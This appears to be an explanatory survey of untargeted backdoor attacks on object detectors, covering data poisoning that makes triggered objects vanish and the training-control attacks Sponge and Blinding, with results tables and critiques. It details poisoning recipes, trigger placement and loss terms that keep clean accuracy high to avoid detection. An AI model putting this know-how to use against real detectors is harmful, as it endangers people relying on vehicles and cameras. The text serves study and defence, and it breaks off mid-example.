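# Untargeted Backdoor Attacks on Object Detectors

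## What an object detector does and what an untargeted backdoor changes

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to identify and locate the objects around them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, and then it fails in the way the attacker planned. In a targeted attack, the failure involves a class the attacker chose. For example, the detector might label cars as persons or miss only persons. An untargeted backdoor has no chosen class, and its trigger makes the detector miss objects of any kind, fill the image with false boxes, or run so slowly that its output comes too late to use.

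These failures occur at different points as a detector turns an image into a final list of boxes, so we describe that process first.

### From image to boxes

The first part of a detector is the backbone, a neural network that turns the pixels into a coarser grid of numbers called the feature map. Each position on the grid describes a patch of the image. The detector proposes one or more candidate boxes at each position, which gives far more candidates than there are objects. Many detectors start each candidate from an anchor, a reference box of fixed size and shape that the network shifts and stretches to fit any object there.

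The detector then scores each candidate box. An objectness score estimates whether the box contains an object rather than background, and class scores estimate which kind of object it is. Some detectors have no objectness score and instead indicate background with low class scores or an extra background class. The detector combines these scores into a confidence, and a filter drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold.

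The remaining boxes still include duplicates, because neighbouring positions tend to produce nearly the same box for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Suppose three candidate boxes for "person" remain, each 50 pixels wide and 100 high, all at the same height in the image. Box A runs from pixel 0 to pixel 50 and has a confidence of 0.9. Box B runs from 10 to 60, with 0.8, and box C from 25 to 75, with 0.6. A and B both lie on one pedestrian, and C lies on a second who stands partly behind the first. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS proceeds as follows:

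1. Sort the boxes by confidence: A, B, C.
2. Move A, the most confident, to the output.
3. Compare A with each box that remains. A and B share 40 × 100 pixels and jointly cover 60 × 100, an IoU of 0.67, so B goes. A and C share 25 × 100 and jointly cover 75 × 100, an IoU of 0.33, so C stays.
4. Move C, now the most confident box left, to the output. No boxes remain, and the procedure stops.

The result is one box per pedestrian. B and C have an IoU of 0.54, so B would have removed C if A had not removed B first. Detectors usually run NMS separately for each class. NMS takes longer when more candidate boxes pass the confidence filter, and latency backdoors exploit this.

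### Four detectors

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) works in two stages. The first, the region proposal network, starts with nine anchors (three sizes times three shapes) at every position of the feature map, or roughly 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. It gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its edges. NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.7 then leaves about 2,000 proposals. The second stage sorts the top-ranked proposals, typically 300 in the paper's tests, into classes or background, and NMS runs again on the final boxes. An attacker can make an object disappear at either stage, since an object that the first stage scores as background may never reach the second.

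One-stage detectors skip the region proposals. One example is YOLOv5, which *What is YOLOv5* (Khanam and Hussain, 2024) describes as a popular choice for devices with limited computing power. It outputs objectness scores, class probabilities and box coordinates in a single pass. It multiplies a box's objectness by its class probability to get the confidence, so a trigger that drives objectness towards zero removes the box even if its class probability is high.

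FCOS is also a one-stage detector, but it has neither anchors nor an objectness score. At each location the network of Tian, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *FCOS*, predicts a score for every class and four distances, from the location to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the box. Locations with a class score above 0.05 yield candidate boxes. A further output, the centre-ness, estimates how near the location lies to the middle of its object. With l, t, r and b for the four distances, the training target is

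centre-ness = √[ (min(l, r) / max(l, r)) × (min(t, b) / max(t, b)) ],

which equals 1 at the exact centre and falls to 0 at an edge. FCOS multiplies this value by the class score to rank the boxes for NMS. Anyone who has written an attack on objectness scores has to rewrite it for FCOS, where background means only that every class score is low.

Transformer detectors of the DETR type don't use NMS. The original model, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), returns a fixed number N of predictions for every image, most of them labeled "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total matching cost. All other predictions should be "no object", so a second box on the same object counts as an error, and the network learns to avoid it. *Object Detection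 with Transformers* (2023) gives N as 100 for COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes. COCO training images contain seven objects on average and 63 at most, so 100 predictions are more than enough, but N also caps the number of boxes that any trigger can produce.

DINO is a later detector of this type. In *DINO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) observed that one-to-one pairing alone still lets some duplicates through, so they added two distorted copies of each true box to the training. The network must restore the mildly distorted copy and label the more distorted one "no object". Transformer detectors can still use NMS, though. In *NMS Strikes Back*, Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained a related detector with several predictions per object, put NMS back in, and got better accuracy than with one-to-one pairing under the same settings.

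### How researchers score a detector

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, a set of boxes that people drew by hand. A detected box is a true positive if it has the same class as a ground-truth box and their IoU meets a threshold, often 0.5. Any other detected box is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has one. A ground-truth box without a matching detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detected boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of ground-truth objects that the detector found. If an image shows four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

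Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve for one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

The score depends heavily on the required IoU. AP50 counts a box as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5, AP75 uses a threshold of 0.75, and the usual COCO figure averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), the reference Faster R-CNN, which has no backdoor, scores 58.1% on AP50, 40.4% on AP75 and 37.4% on the COCO average. Backdoor studies report mAP both on images without the trigger (clean mAP) and on images with it (poisoned mAP), although a low poisoned mAP does not by itself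 prove that the detector missed the marked objects.

### Backdoors and the attacker's access

A working backdoor meets two conditions, which Luo and colleagues call effectiveness and stealthiness. Effectiveness means that the detector fails when the trigger appears. Stealthiness means that without the trigger, it performs about as well as a detector trained on clean data. This protects the attacker, because a customer will normally test a new detector on ordinary images. Backdoor attacks differ from adversarial attacks, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input to mislead it.

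The trigger itself can be quite plain. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, used a small chessboard pattern and blended it into the image:

x′ = α ⊗ t + (1 − α) ⊗ x.

Here x is the original image, t the trigger, α the trigger's opacity and ⊗ element-by-element multiplication. In the main tests α was 0.5, which makes the pattern half transparent. Other attackers stick a printed patch on an object or put a real object, such as a basketball, in front of the camera as the trigger.

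What an attacker can do depends on how much of the training they control. In a poison-only attack, the attacker changes only some of the training data and doesn't know the model's structure or its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Chan and colleagues describe a realistic way to do this, in which the attacker alters the images and annotations in a small part of a public dataset, then releases the altered version on the internet, where a developer downloads it. In a training-control attack, the attacker also runs the training and can rewrite the loss function. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume this stronger access in *Detector Collapse*. A company is exposed to this kind of attack when it hands training to an outside platform or downloads a trained model from an untrusted source.

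The two routes can combine, since a developer may unknowingly pass on a model with a backdoor from poisoned data. Chan and colleagues tested whether such a backdoor survives fine-tuning, in which the next user continues training the model on new data. They trained detectors on poisoned COCO data and then fine-tuned them on clean images from the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset. A trigger for making people disappear still worked on 63.0% of the attacked boxes in Faster R-CNN and on 50.9% in YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector. Triggers for changing an object's class succeeded less than 20% of the time.

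Papers measure the effort a poison-only attack takes by its poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker alters. The rate is hard to interpret unless the paper says whether it counts images or objects. COCO has about seven objects per image, so an attacker who marks a single object in 5% of the images alters about 0.7% of the objects.

### Four targeted attacks from 2022

Chan and colleagues named four attacks on detectors. All four are poison-only and have a target class, which was "person" in the main experiments.

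- In an object generation attack, the detector reports an object of the target class at the trigger, where no such object stands.
- In a regional misclassification attack, an object that carries the trigger receives the target class.
- In a global misclassification attack, one trigger in the image gives every detected object the target class.
- In an object disappearance attack, an object of the target class goes undetected when it carries the trigger.

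The attacker produces each effect by editing the annotations of the poisoned images. For generation, the attacker adds a false box around the trigger. For misclassification, the attacker leaves the boxes in place and changes their class. For disappearance, the attacker deletes the boxes of the target class.

The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked objects on which the intended error occurs. For disappearance, Chan and colleagues also count a box as gone if its confidence drops from above 0.5 to below 0.5. In this literature, a "vanished" box may therefore be one that the network still proposes but the confidence filter discards. In their experiments, vanished boxes had average confidences below 0.22, whereas boxes of the target class averaged more than 0.75 without the trigger.

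### What "untargeted" can mean

All four of these attacks are targeted, including the global one, which gives every box in the image the class that the attacker picked. Whether an attack has a target class is separate from how much of the image it affects, and papers that call an attack "untargeted" differ on the second point.

Luo and colleagues use "untargeted" for an object-level attack. Any object that carries the trigger, whether a bear or a stop sign, goes undetected, and the attack is not meant to affect nearby objects without the trigger. The attacker has to get the trigger onto the object, which is easy for somebody who wants to walk past a camera undetected but harder for somebody who wants a car's detector to miss a stranger.

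In a scene-level attack one trigger anywhere in the image spoils detection across all of it. The definition in *Detector Collapse* mentions no class and no particular box. Let F be the detector, x an image, y its correct annotations, G(x) the same image with the trigger, L the loss and E the average over images. The attack is effective, by a margin m, if

E[L(F(x); y)] + m ≤ E[L(F(G(x)); y)].

The trigger must raise the average error by at least m. A second condition keeps the average error on clean images below a fixed bound. Any kind of mistake will satisfy the first condition. One version of the paper's attack suppresses boxes throughout the image, and another fills the image with false ones.

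A latency backdoor slows the detector down. The flooding version of Detector Collapse also fits this category, because its surplus candidate boxes give NMS more to process. The scene-level and latency categories therefore overlap, but they are still worth separating because a detector can return false boxes on time or correct boxes late.

Computer security distinguishes integrity, which fails when an answer is wrong, from availability, which fails when a service cannot be used. An object-level attack mainly violates integrity. One entry is missing from the detector's list, which can be fatal, but the other entries remain usable. A scene-level attack makes the whole list wrong, so the vehicle in effect has no detector while the trigger is in view. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their attack as a denial of service.

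The loss of availability can be measured as delay. In the same paper's tests on an RTX 4090 graphics card, a YOLOv5 without a backdoor took 5.1 milliseconds per image, and one under the flooding attack took 114.3 milliseconds. A camera that records 30 images a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. The detector without a backdoor keeps up easily, but the attacked one processes fewer than nine images a second, so the system must either discard more than two thirds of the images or fall further behind with each one. Integrity also suffers, because a late box marks where a cyclist used to be, even if it was correct for its own image.

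## 2022 and 2023: poisoned training data that makes any marked object vanish

The first backdoors that hid objects from a detector worked on a single class. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (January 2022), the trigger was a T-shirt, and people who wore it went undetected. The disappearance attack that Chan and colleagues published in May also had one target class. Luo and colleagues introduced the first trigger that could hide an object of any class, in a five-page paper of November 2022 that the signal-processing conference ICASSP accepted for 2023. Like Chan's attack, theirs is poison-only. They call it the first backdoor attack on object detection and mention Chan's only as concurrent, but that claim is too broad because the T-shirt attack came earlier.

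### Shrinking the box to nothing

Luo and colleagues treat every annotated object as one training sample. Its annotation has five values,

a = [x̂, ŷ, w, h, c],

where x̂ and ŷ give the centre of the box, w and h its width and height, and c the class. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random share p of the objects in the dataset. This share is the poisoning rate.
2. Blend the trigger into the image of each chosen object, with the formula that Chan and colleagues used.
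3. Set the width and height of the object's box to zero, so that [x̂, ŷ, w, h, c] becomes [x̂, ŷ, 0, 0, c].
4. Put the altered objects back among the untouched ones and release the dataset.

The victim trains a detector on this dataset in the usual way. Later, the attacker puts the trigger on any object they want the detector to miss.

The trigger's opacity can vary from pixel to pixel. If it is 1 inside a small patch and 0 elsewhere, the trigger replaces the pixels under the patch. Suppose the attacker picks a bear whose box is 200 pixels wide and 150 high, centred at (320, 240). In the main experiments, the trigger is a tenth of the box's width and height, so the attacker pastes a white patch of 20 by 15 pixels onto the middle of the bear, covering 1% of the box. The attacker also changes the annotation from [320, 240, 200, 150, bear] to [320, 240, 0, 0, bear].

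This edit reverses what the detector learns from the bear. During training, a candidate box typically counts as a correct example if its IoU with some ground-truth box reaches a threshold such as 0.5. Because the edited box has no area, even a candidate that fits the bear perfectly has an intersection of 0 with it and a union of 30,000 pixels, which gives an IoU of 0. The candidate therefore counts as background, and the loss penalises the network for any confidence that an object is there.

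It is less obvious why the network should link the background label to the patch instead of becoming worse at finding bears. An experiment on missing annotations, unrelated to attacks, helps explain this. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) removed 30% of the boxes in the PASCAL VOC training data, spread evenly over the classes, and trained a Faster R-CNN on the rest. Its AP50 fell only from 81.3% to 76.8%. The detector still gave fairly high scores to objects without a box, including those in its own training images. This makes sense if the objects that lost their boxes look no different from those that kept them, because the network then has no feature it can use to tell them apart.

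The attacker's patch gives the network a feature that predicts a missing box. An object's class doesn't predict one, because most objects of every class, including bears, still have their boxes in the poisoned data. The network can therefore reduce its loss by lowering its scores only where the patch appears. The results of Luo and colleagues fit this explanation, but they did not look inside their detectors to confirm it.

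In Faster R-CNN, the association probably forms mainly in the second stage. Wu and colleagues point out that the region proposal network trains on a small random sample of background anchors, for example 128 out of hundreds of thousands, so few of them will lie on an unboxed object. The second stage handles far fewer regions, and many of them contain objects, so a missing box affects it more.

Luo and colleagues describe the edit both as removing the box and as setting its size to zero. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the victim's software. The data loader in MMDetection, a common library for training detectors, silently skips any box less than one pixel wide or high, so zeroing a box has the same effect as deleting it. In torchvision, another common library, the detector code stops training at the first zeroed box and reports that all boxes should have positive height and width,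 according to Debian's copy of *generalized_rcnn.py*. An attacker who doesn't know which library the victim uses would therefore do better to delete the annotation. Luo and colleagues do not name the library they used. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, suspect that zeroed boxes caused the duplicate and misplaced boxes they saw when they repeated the attack.

### Results on three detectors

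Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on COCO with three detectors: Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN (which starts from a small set of learned boxes instead of a dense grid of anchors) and the one-stage detector TOOD. For each detector, they trained one model on clean data and one on data in which 5% of objects were poisoned. They then tested both models on the ordinary test images and on a copy of those images in which every object carried a patch.

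| Detector | Training data | mAP without patches | mAP with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | clean | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | poisoned | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | clean | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| Sparse R-CNN | poisoned | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | clean | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| TOOD | poisoned | 41.1 | 13.5 |

The poisoned models lose 0.5 to 1.0 points on ordinary images, which a customer could easily attribute to chance variation between training runs.

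A white square in the middle of an object hides part of it, which might be enough to make any detector do worse. The models trained on clean data are the control for this effect. With the patches added, the clean Faster R-CNN's score falls by 2.2 points, from 37.4 to 35.2. The poisoned model scores 10.6 on the same images, a further 24.6 points lower. Covering 1% of each object therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the total fall, and the rest must come from what the model learned in training.

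The control does not establish that the marked objects vanished, because a detector can also lose mAP by drawing two boxes on one object, misplacing a box or giving it the wrong class. Luo and colleagues did not count how many objects received no box. The attack is meant to leave an unmarked pedestrian visible beside a marked one, but the test cannot measure this selectivity because every object in the patched test set is marked. Only example pictures show marked objects disappearing while others keep their boxes.

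The attack was weakest on small objects. On patched images, the three poisoned detectors kept about 40% of the clean models' average precision for small objects and roughly 20% for medium-sized ones. For large objects, the share ranged from 19% in Sparse R-CNN to 37% in TOOD. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, so a patch covering 1% of a small object is at most about ten pixels, and the network may often have failed to detect it.

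Luo and colleagues varied the trigger pattern and the poisoning rate on Faster R-CNN. Across four patterns, the poisoned models scored between 8.8 and 10.6 on patched images and 36.8 or 36.9 on clean ones, while the model trained on clean data scored at least 34.7 on patched images with every pattern. They conclude that an attacker can use any pattern. The evidence is good for patterns of this size in the middle of the object, but they did not test other sizes or positions. Poisoning more objects made the attack stronger but lowered accuracy on clean images, so a stronger attack is harder to conceal.

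Luo and colleagues tested the attack physically by printing the patch, sticking it on objects such as a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filming them with an iPhone. In the published pictures, the poisoned Sparse R-CNN detects the objects without the patch and misses those with it. The pictures show that a printed patch can work, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often it does, or give figures for distance, angle or lighting.

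### Leaving every annotation correct

This method requires the attacker to tamper with annotations, which leaves marked objects without a proper box. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, try to avoid this by changing only the images and requiring that the objects visible in each image still match those listed in its annotation file. Researchers in image classification call this kind of poisoning "clean-label".

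Cheng and colleagues present their attack as the first clean-label backdoor on detectors, but *TransCAB* had described one in September 2022. That attack exploits the automatic shrinking of large photographs before training. The attacker alters a photograph so that it looks harmless at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk to the network's input size. The smaller picture contains a person in the trigger T-shirt, but annotators have drawn no box around that person. This works only if the attacker knows the input size and the scaling method. Cheng and colleagues don't need to know either, and their trigger hides objects of any class.

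Their idea is to put the trigger where there is nothing to detect. Any detector has to learn which parts of an image are background, and the loss function of the classic YOLO detectors has a term for this:

L_noobj = λ_noobj Σ_i Σ_j 1_ij (C_ij − Ĉ_ij)².

The sums run over the grid cells i and the anchors j in each cell. The factor 1_ij equals 1 if the anchor is not responsible for any object and 0 otherwise, and λ_noobj is a fixed weight. C_ij is the network's confidence that there is an object, and Ĉ_ij is its target value, which is 0 for background. If the network gives a patch of sky a confidence of 0.4, the term adds 0.16 times the weight to the loss, and training pushes the confidence down. When the same pattern appears repeatedly in regions treated as background, the network can learn to use it as evidence of background.

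For each image they want to poison, the attackers run a short procedure:

1. Draw a random position for the trigger.
2. Compare that position with every annotated box and with the triggers already in the image. If it overlaps any of them, draw again.
3. Blend the trigger into the image and add its position to the list of occupied areas.
4. Repeat until the image contains the planned number of triggers, five in the main experiments.

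Keeping the triggers out of the boxes protects the detector's accuracy on clean images, but it also means the detector never trains on an object with the trigger on it, which is what the attacker will use later. Luo's method trains the network on thousands of marked objects labelled as background, whereas Cheng's trains it on objects and triggers separately. When somebody puts the trigger on a car, the car's features raise the detector's confidence and the trigger lowers it, so the attack works only if the trigger has the stronger effect.

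Heat maps of two poisoned detectors suggest that they learn to associate the trigger with background. When an object carries the trigger, YOLOv3's confidence drops at that location. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network's foreground score drops, so the failure begins in the first stage. Cheng and colleagues also found that the attack's success rate was very high after a single pass through the training data. They suspect that the network learns the association quickly because much background consists of simple textures, such as brick walls or calm water, which resemble a simple trigger more than they resemble a bicycle.

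### How Cheng and colleagues counted success

It was unclear from Luo's experiments how many objects had actually disappeared. Cheng and colleagues report an attack success rate instead of a poisoned mAP, and they use two rules to choose which objects receive a trigger.

A disappearance counts as a success only if the poisoned detector finds the object when the trigger is absent, with the right class and an IoU above 0.5. Otherwise, objects the detector would have missed anyway would count as successes. The object must also be at least five times as wide and five times as high as the trigger, so the trigger covers at most 4% of its box. This guards against objects disappearing simply because the trigger hides them, but it also restricts the result to fairly large objects. With the standard trigger of 30 by 30 pixels, an object must measure at least 150 by 150 pixels, and many objects in COCO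 are smaller.

The trigger was a square of coarse random noise, and Cheng and colleagues trained the detectors on COCO's 118,000 training images. As a further control, they tested the same triggers on detectors trained on clean data.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Clean mAP, unpoisoned model | Clean mAP, poisoned model | Attack success rate | Objects lost by unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
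| YOLOv3 | 10% | 44.3 | 43.6 | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 53.9 | 53.6 | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 40.3 | 40.1 | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 39.9 | 39.1 | 50.7% | 1.6% |

The control again rules out the possibility that the trigger merely hides the objects. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, Cheng and colleagues put triggers in every training image and still got lower success rates than they did for the two YOLO models with triggers in a tenth of the images. They do not explain the gap, but in DETR's case, part of the reason may be how it learns background. YOLO assigns a target of 0 to particular places in the image, while DETR assigns the label "no object" to whichever predictions are left after it pairs predictions with true objects. Those leftover predictions need not correspond to the trigger's location.

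The best-known number from the paper, a success rate above 92% with 5% of the images poisoned, is a result for YOLOv3 alone. Cheng and colleagues measured how success on that detector changed with the poisoning rate:

| Share of images poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 43.5 |
| 50% | 93.1% | 43.5 |
| 20% | 91.9% | 42.0 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 43.6 |
| 5% | 92.6% | 43.9 |
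| 1% | 43.9% | 42.5 |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 50% makes almost no difference to the attack's success rate. At 1% the success rate falls by more than half, so the attack needs somewhere between 1% and 5% of the images to be poisoned to work reliably. The clean mAP doesn't track the poisoning rate. It is higher with 50% of the images poisoned than with 1%, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise between training runs.

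The attack appeared even more effective in the other tests on YOLOv3. A single trigger per image gave 99.3%, a half-transparent trigger 98.7%, a copyright mark instead of noise 99.4% and a trigger of 10 by 10 pixels 97.9%. But Cheng and colleagues changed one setting at a time and always poisoned all the training images, so the tests don't show whether one faint copyright mark in 5% of the images would be enough. The result for trigger size is also harder to interpret, because the size rule lets smaller objects into the test when the trigger is smaller.

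The backdoor also worked on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, where a detector poisoned through its COCO training data missed 97.5% of the marked objects. Because BDD100K consists of recorded footage, the triggers were added digitally, so the test doesn't show whether printed triggers would work.

### What each method asks of the attacker

Both papers give a poisoning rate of 5%, but Luo and colleagues mean 5% of objects, while Cheng and colleagues mean 5% of images. COCO's training set has about seven objects per image and some 800,000 in total, so Luo's attacker marks about 40,000. The attacker chooses them at random, so an image with seven objects has a 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, chance of containing at least one marked object, and the attacker may have to alter up to 35,000 images. Cheng's attacker places 29,500 triggers in 5,900 images. The number of patches is of the same order, but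 Luo's method alters several times as many images.

The two attacks also require different access. Luo's attacker must be able to change annotations, as a dataset publisher or an annotation company can. Cheng's attacker only has to change pictures. The placement procedure uses the annotated boxes, but a person could place the trigger away from the objects by eye. Somebody could therefore post poisoned photographs on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. If honest annotators then draw the boxes, Cheng's attack still works, because nobody would draw a box around a square of noise in the sky. Luo's attack would fail, because the annotators would draw a box around the marked bear and the detector would learn to detect bears with white squares on them.

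The papers disagree about what an inspector would notice. Cheng and colleagues argue that a person can easily see that an image contains more objects than its annotation file lists. Luo and colleagues treat such a mismatch as normal, since annotators often miss objects in crowded images. Neither group tested this on inspectors, but other work supports Luo's claim that annotations are often incomplete. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 17% of COCO objects have no box, and *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) argues that the presence of a box is usually reliable while its absence is not. One object without a box is therefore weak evidence of an attack. By Wu's estimate, COCO itself does not meet Cheng's condition that the visible objects match the listed ones.

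An inspector has a better chance of spotting the poisoning by looking at the images and annotations together. In Luo's dataset, objects with a white square in the middle lack a usable box, a pattern that is easy to search for once someone has noticed two or three examples. If the attacker set the boxes' width and height to zero instead of deleting them, a one-line script will find every poisoned object, because the file still lists its class and centre. Cheng's annotation files show no sign of the poisoning, so an inspector has to rely on the images. Five opaque squares of noise are conspicuous in a photograph, but a copyright mark is much less so because many ordinary photographs have one.

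It is harder to decide which attack works better. On Faster R-CNN, the only detector both groups tested, Luo reports a mAP of 10.6 with 5% of the objects poisoned, and Cheng reports a success rate of 77.0% with triggers in every image. A mAP cannot be converted into a share of vanished objects, and the two groups used different triggers and different rules about object size. When Dunnett and colleagues later measured both attacks in the same way, most success rates were far lower than the original papers suggested.

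## 2024: Detector Collapse, one trigger that disables detection across the whole image

Zhang and colleagues presented Detector Collapse at the AI conference IJCAI in August 2024. It needs only one trigger, placed anywhere in the image, to affect the detector's whole output. With the attacks of 2022 and 2023, someone who wanted a car's detector to miss five pedestrians had to put a trigger on all five. The Sponge version of Detector Collapse floods the output with false boxes, and the Blinding version suppresses boxes throughout the image. Both are training-control attacks.

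### A second loss for images with the trigger

An attacker who can only edit training data has to cause the failure through that data, as Luo and colleagues did by shrinking boxes to zero size. Zhang's attacker can change the loss function instead, so the annotations stay correct. The detector still trains on the ordinary detection loss for clean images, but images with the trigger have a second loss that falls as the detector gets worse in the way the attacker wants.

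In principle, the attacker faces a nested problem: among all models that minimise the ordinary loss on clean images, find the one with the largest loss on triggered images. Zhang and colleagues do not try to solve this directly. They use a backdoor loss, L_b, which is low when the detector makes one particular type of mistake. With F for the detector, G(x) for the image with the trigger, L for the ordinary loss and y for the correct annotation, training minimises

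α₁ L_b(F(G(x))) + α₂ L(F(x); y)

over the training images. The weights α₁ and α₂ determine how much each loss counts. The trigger is the only consistent difference between the images under the two losses, so the network can keep both low only by responding to the trigger.

Correct annotations do less to hide this attack than they do to hide Cheng's. Cheng's attacker releases pictures that other people may inspect and annotate, whereas Zhang's attacker delivers a finished model to a customer who may never see the data. The annotations can stay correct because the backdoor loss doesn't require false ones. None of the three terms in Sponge's loss refers to the annotation.

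### Sponge: more boxes, more confidence, less overlap

A false box has to get through three stages to reach the output. The detector must treat a piece of background as an object, the box must pass the confidence filter, and NMS must not remove it as a duplicate. Sponge has one term for each stage:

L_b = −λ₁ L_obj + λ₂ L_cls + λ₃ L_box,

with λ₁ = 0.6, λ₂ = 0.3 and λ₃ = 0.1.

The objectness term adds up the probability that each region r of the triggered image is foreground:

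L_obj = Σ_r P(r is foreground).

Because of the minus sign, training raises this sum. In YOLOv5 the probabilities are the objectness scores, and in Faster R-CNN they come from the region proposal network. Zhang and colleagues observe that raising objectness alone produces many extra boxes in one-stage detectors, but the filter removes many of them because their confidence is low.

The classification term is meant to get these boxes past the filter by raising their class probabilities. With p for a box's class probability and ε for a tiny positive constant, it is the average of

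−log(max(1 − p, ε))

over a selected set of candidate boxes.

The box term shrinks the candidate boxes by penalising the average of (wh / S)², where w and h are a box's width and height and S is the area of the image. Smaller boxes at the same spacing overlap less, so NMS removes fewer of them. For example, two 100 by 100 pixel false boxes placed side by side with their centres 20 pixels apart share 8,000 pixels and jointly cover 12,000. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 removes one. At 30 by 30 pixels, they share 300 pixels and cover 1,500, an IoU of 0.2, and both survive. Squaring the area concentrates the penalty on large boxes. A box that covers a quarter of the image adds 0.0625 to the sum being averaged, while one that covers a hundredth adds 0.0001.

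More surviving boxes also mean more comparisons for NMS, and the attack is called Sponge because it soaks up computing time. Standard NMS compares each pair of boxes at most once, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes. Zhang and colleagues incorrectly describe its running time as factorial.

The three weights understate the role of objectness unless the code rescales L_obj. As printed, L_obj is a sum over all regions, while the other two terms are averages, so it will be far larger than they are. If 20,000 anchors each have a foreground probability of 0.5, L_obj equals 10,000, whereas L_box cannot exceed 1 for boxes inside the image.

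### The sign of the classification term

The printed classification term has the opposite effect to the one Zhang and colleagues describe. The expression −log(1 − p) increases with the class probability p, from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 2.30 at p = 0.9. The term is added to the loss, which training lowers, so training would push p towards 0. The confidence filter would then discard the boxes that Sponge is supposed to get through.

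An earlier preprint by Zhang and colleagues has the same formula, including the plus sign, so a later revision did not introduce the problem. The conference version also says the term improves the class probability of candidate boxes. A minus sign in front of λ₂ would achieve this, as would replacing 1 − p with p. A missing minus sign is the more likely explanation because the constant ε caps the term. As p approaches 1, −log(1 − p) grows without limit, so a procedure that raises p needs a cap, while one that pushes p towards 0 would hardly ever reach it.

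The accuracy results don't show which sign the experiments used. With the printed sign, correct boxes would lose confidence along with false ones, so the mAP could still fall close to zero. The delay that Zhang and colleagues measured is better evidence, because surplus boxes slow NMS only if they pass the confidence filter. On COCO, Sponge made their YOLOv5 take about 7 times as long per image on a CPU and about 22 times as long on each of two GPUs, so the code probably did raise confidence. Implementing the formula as printed may produce an attack closer to Blinding.

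### Blinding: low objectness and undecided classes

Blinding uses the same objectness sum with the opposite sign:

L_b = λ₁ L_obj − λ₂ L_ent.

Training now lowers the foreground probability of every region in the triggered image. It also raises L_ent, the average entropy of the detector's class predictions. The entropy of a set of class probabilities p_j is

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j.

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share, which is 1.25% each for COCO's 80 classes. Suppose YOLOv5 gives a pedestrian an objectness of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9 for "person", so the confidence is 0.45. If the trigger spreads the class probability evenly, the confidence falls to 0.006 even though the objectness hasn't changed. The filter then removes the box because no class is likely enough, not because the detector has identified the pedestrian as background.

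Zhang and colleagues first define the spread of predictions by counting what share of the objects whose true class is c the detector assigns to each class, then taking the entropy of those shares. Training can't use this quantity because counts don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so L_ent takes the entropy of each object's own probabilities instead. The two quantities can differ greatly. If a detector confidently labels half of all cats as dogs, the spread by counting is high, but the entropy of each prediction is close to 0. L_ent suits Blinding better than the counting definition because the detector filters each box by its own confidence.

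The entropy term probably matters more in Faster R-CNN than in YOLOv5. In YOLOv5, low objectness is enough to remove a box. Faster R-CNN ranks its proposals by objectness and passes the top 300 to the second stage, so lowering every score by the same proportion doesn't change which proposals pass. The second stage then has to reject them. Zhang and colleagues call the objectness score a vulnerability that current detectors share, but FCOS and DETR have no separate objectness score. The experiments don't include either detector.

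### Balancing the two losses

The clean loss and the backdoor loss pull the same network weights in different directions. Giving the backdoor loss too much influence lowers accuracy on clean images, which a customer may notice, while giving it too little keeps the network from learning the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose α₁ and α₂ with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012.

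A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the network's weights the opposite way. MGDA calculates one gradient for each loss, g₁ for the backdoor and g₂ for the clean images. It then finds the shortest weighted average of the two:

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², where α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither is negative.

In a network with only two weights, the gradients might be g₁ = (5, 1) for the backdoor loss and g₂ = (−1, 1) for the clean loss. Equal values of α give a combined gradient of (2, 1). A small training step lowers each loss in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient with the combined one. For the backdoor loss, this is 5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 11, so the loss falls by 11 units. For the clean loss, it is −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, so the loss rises by one unit and the detector gets slightly worse on ordinary images.

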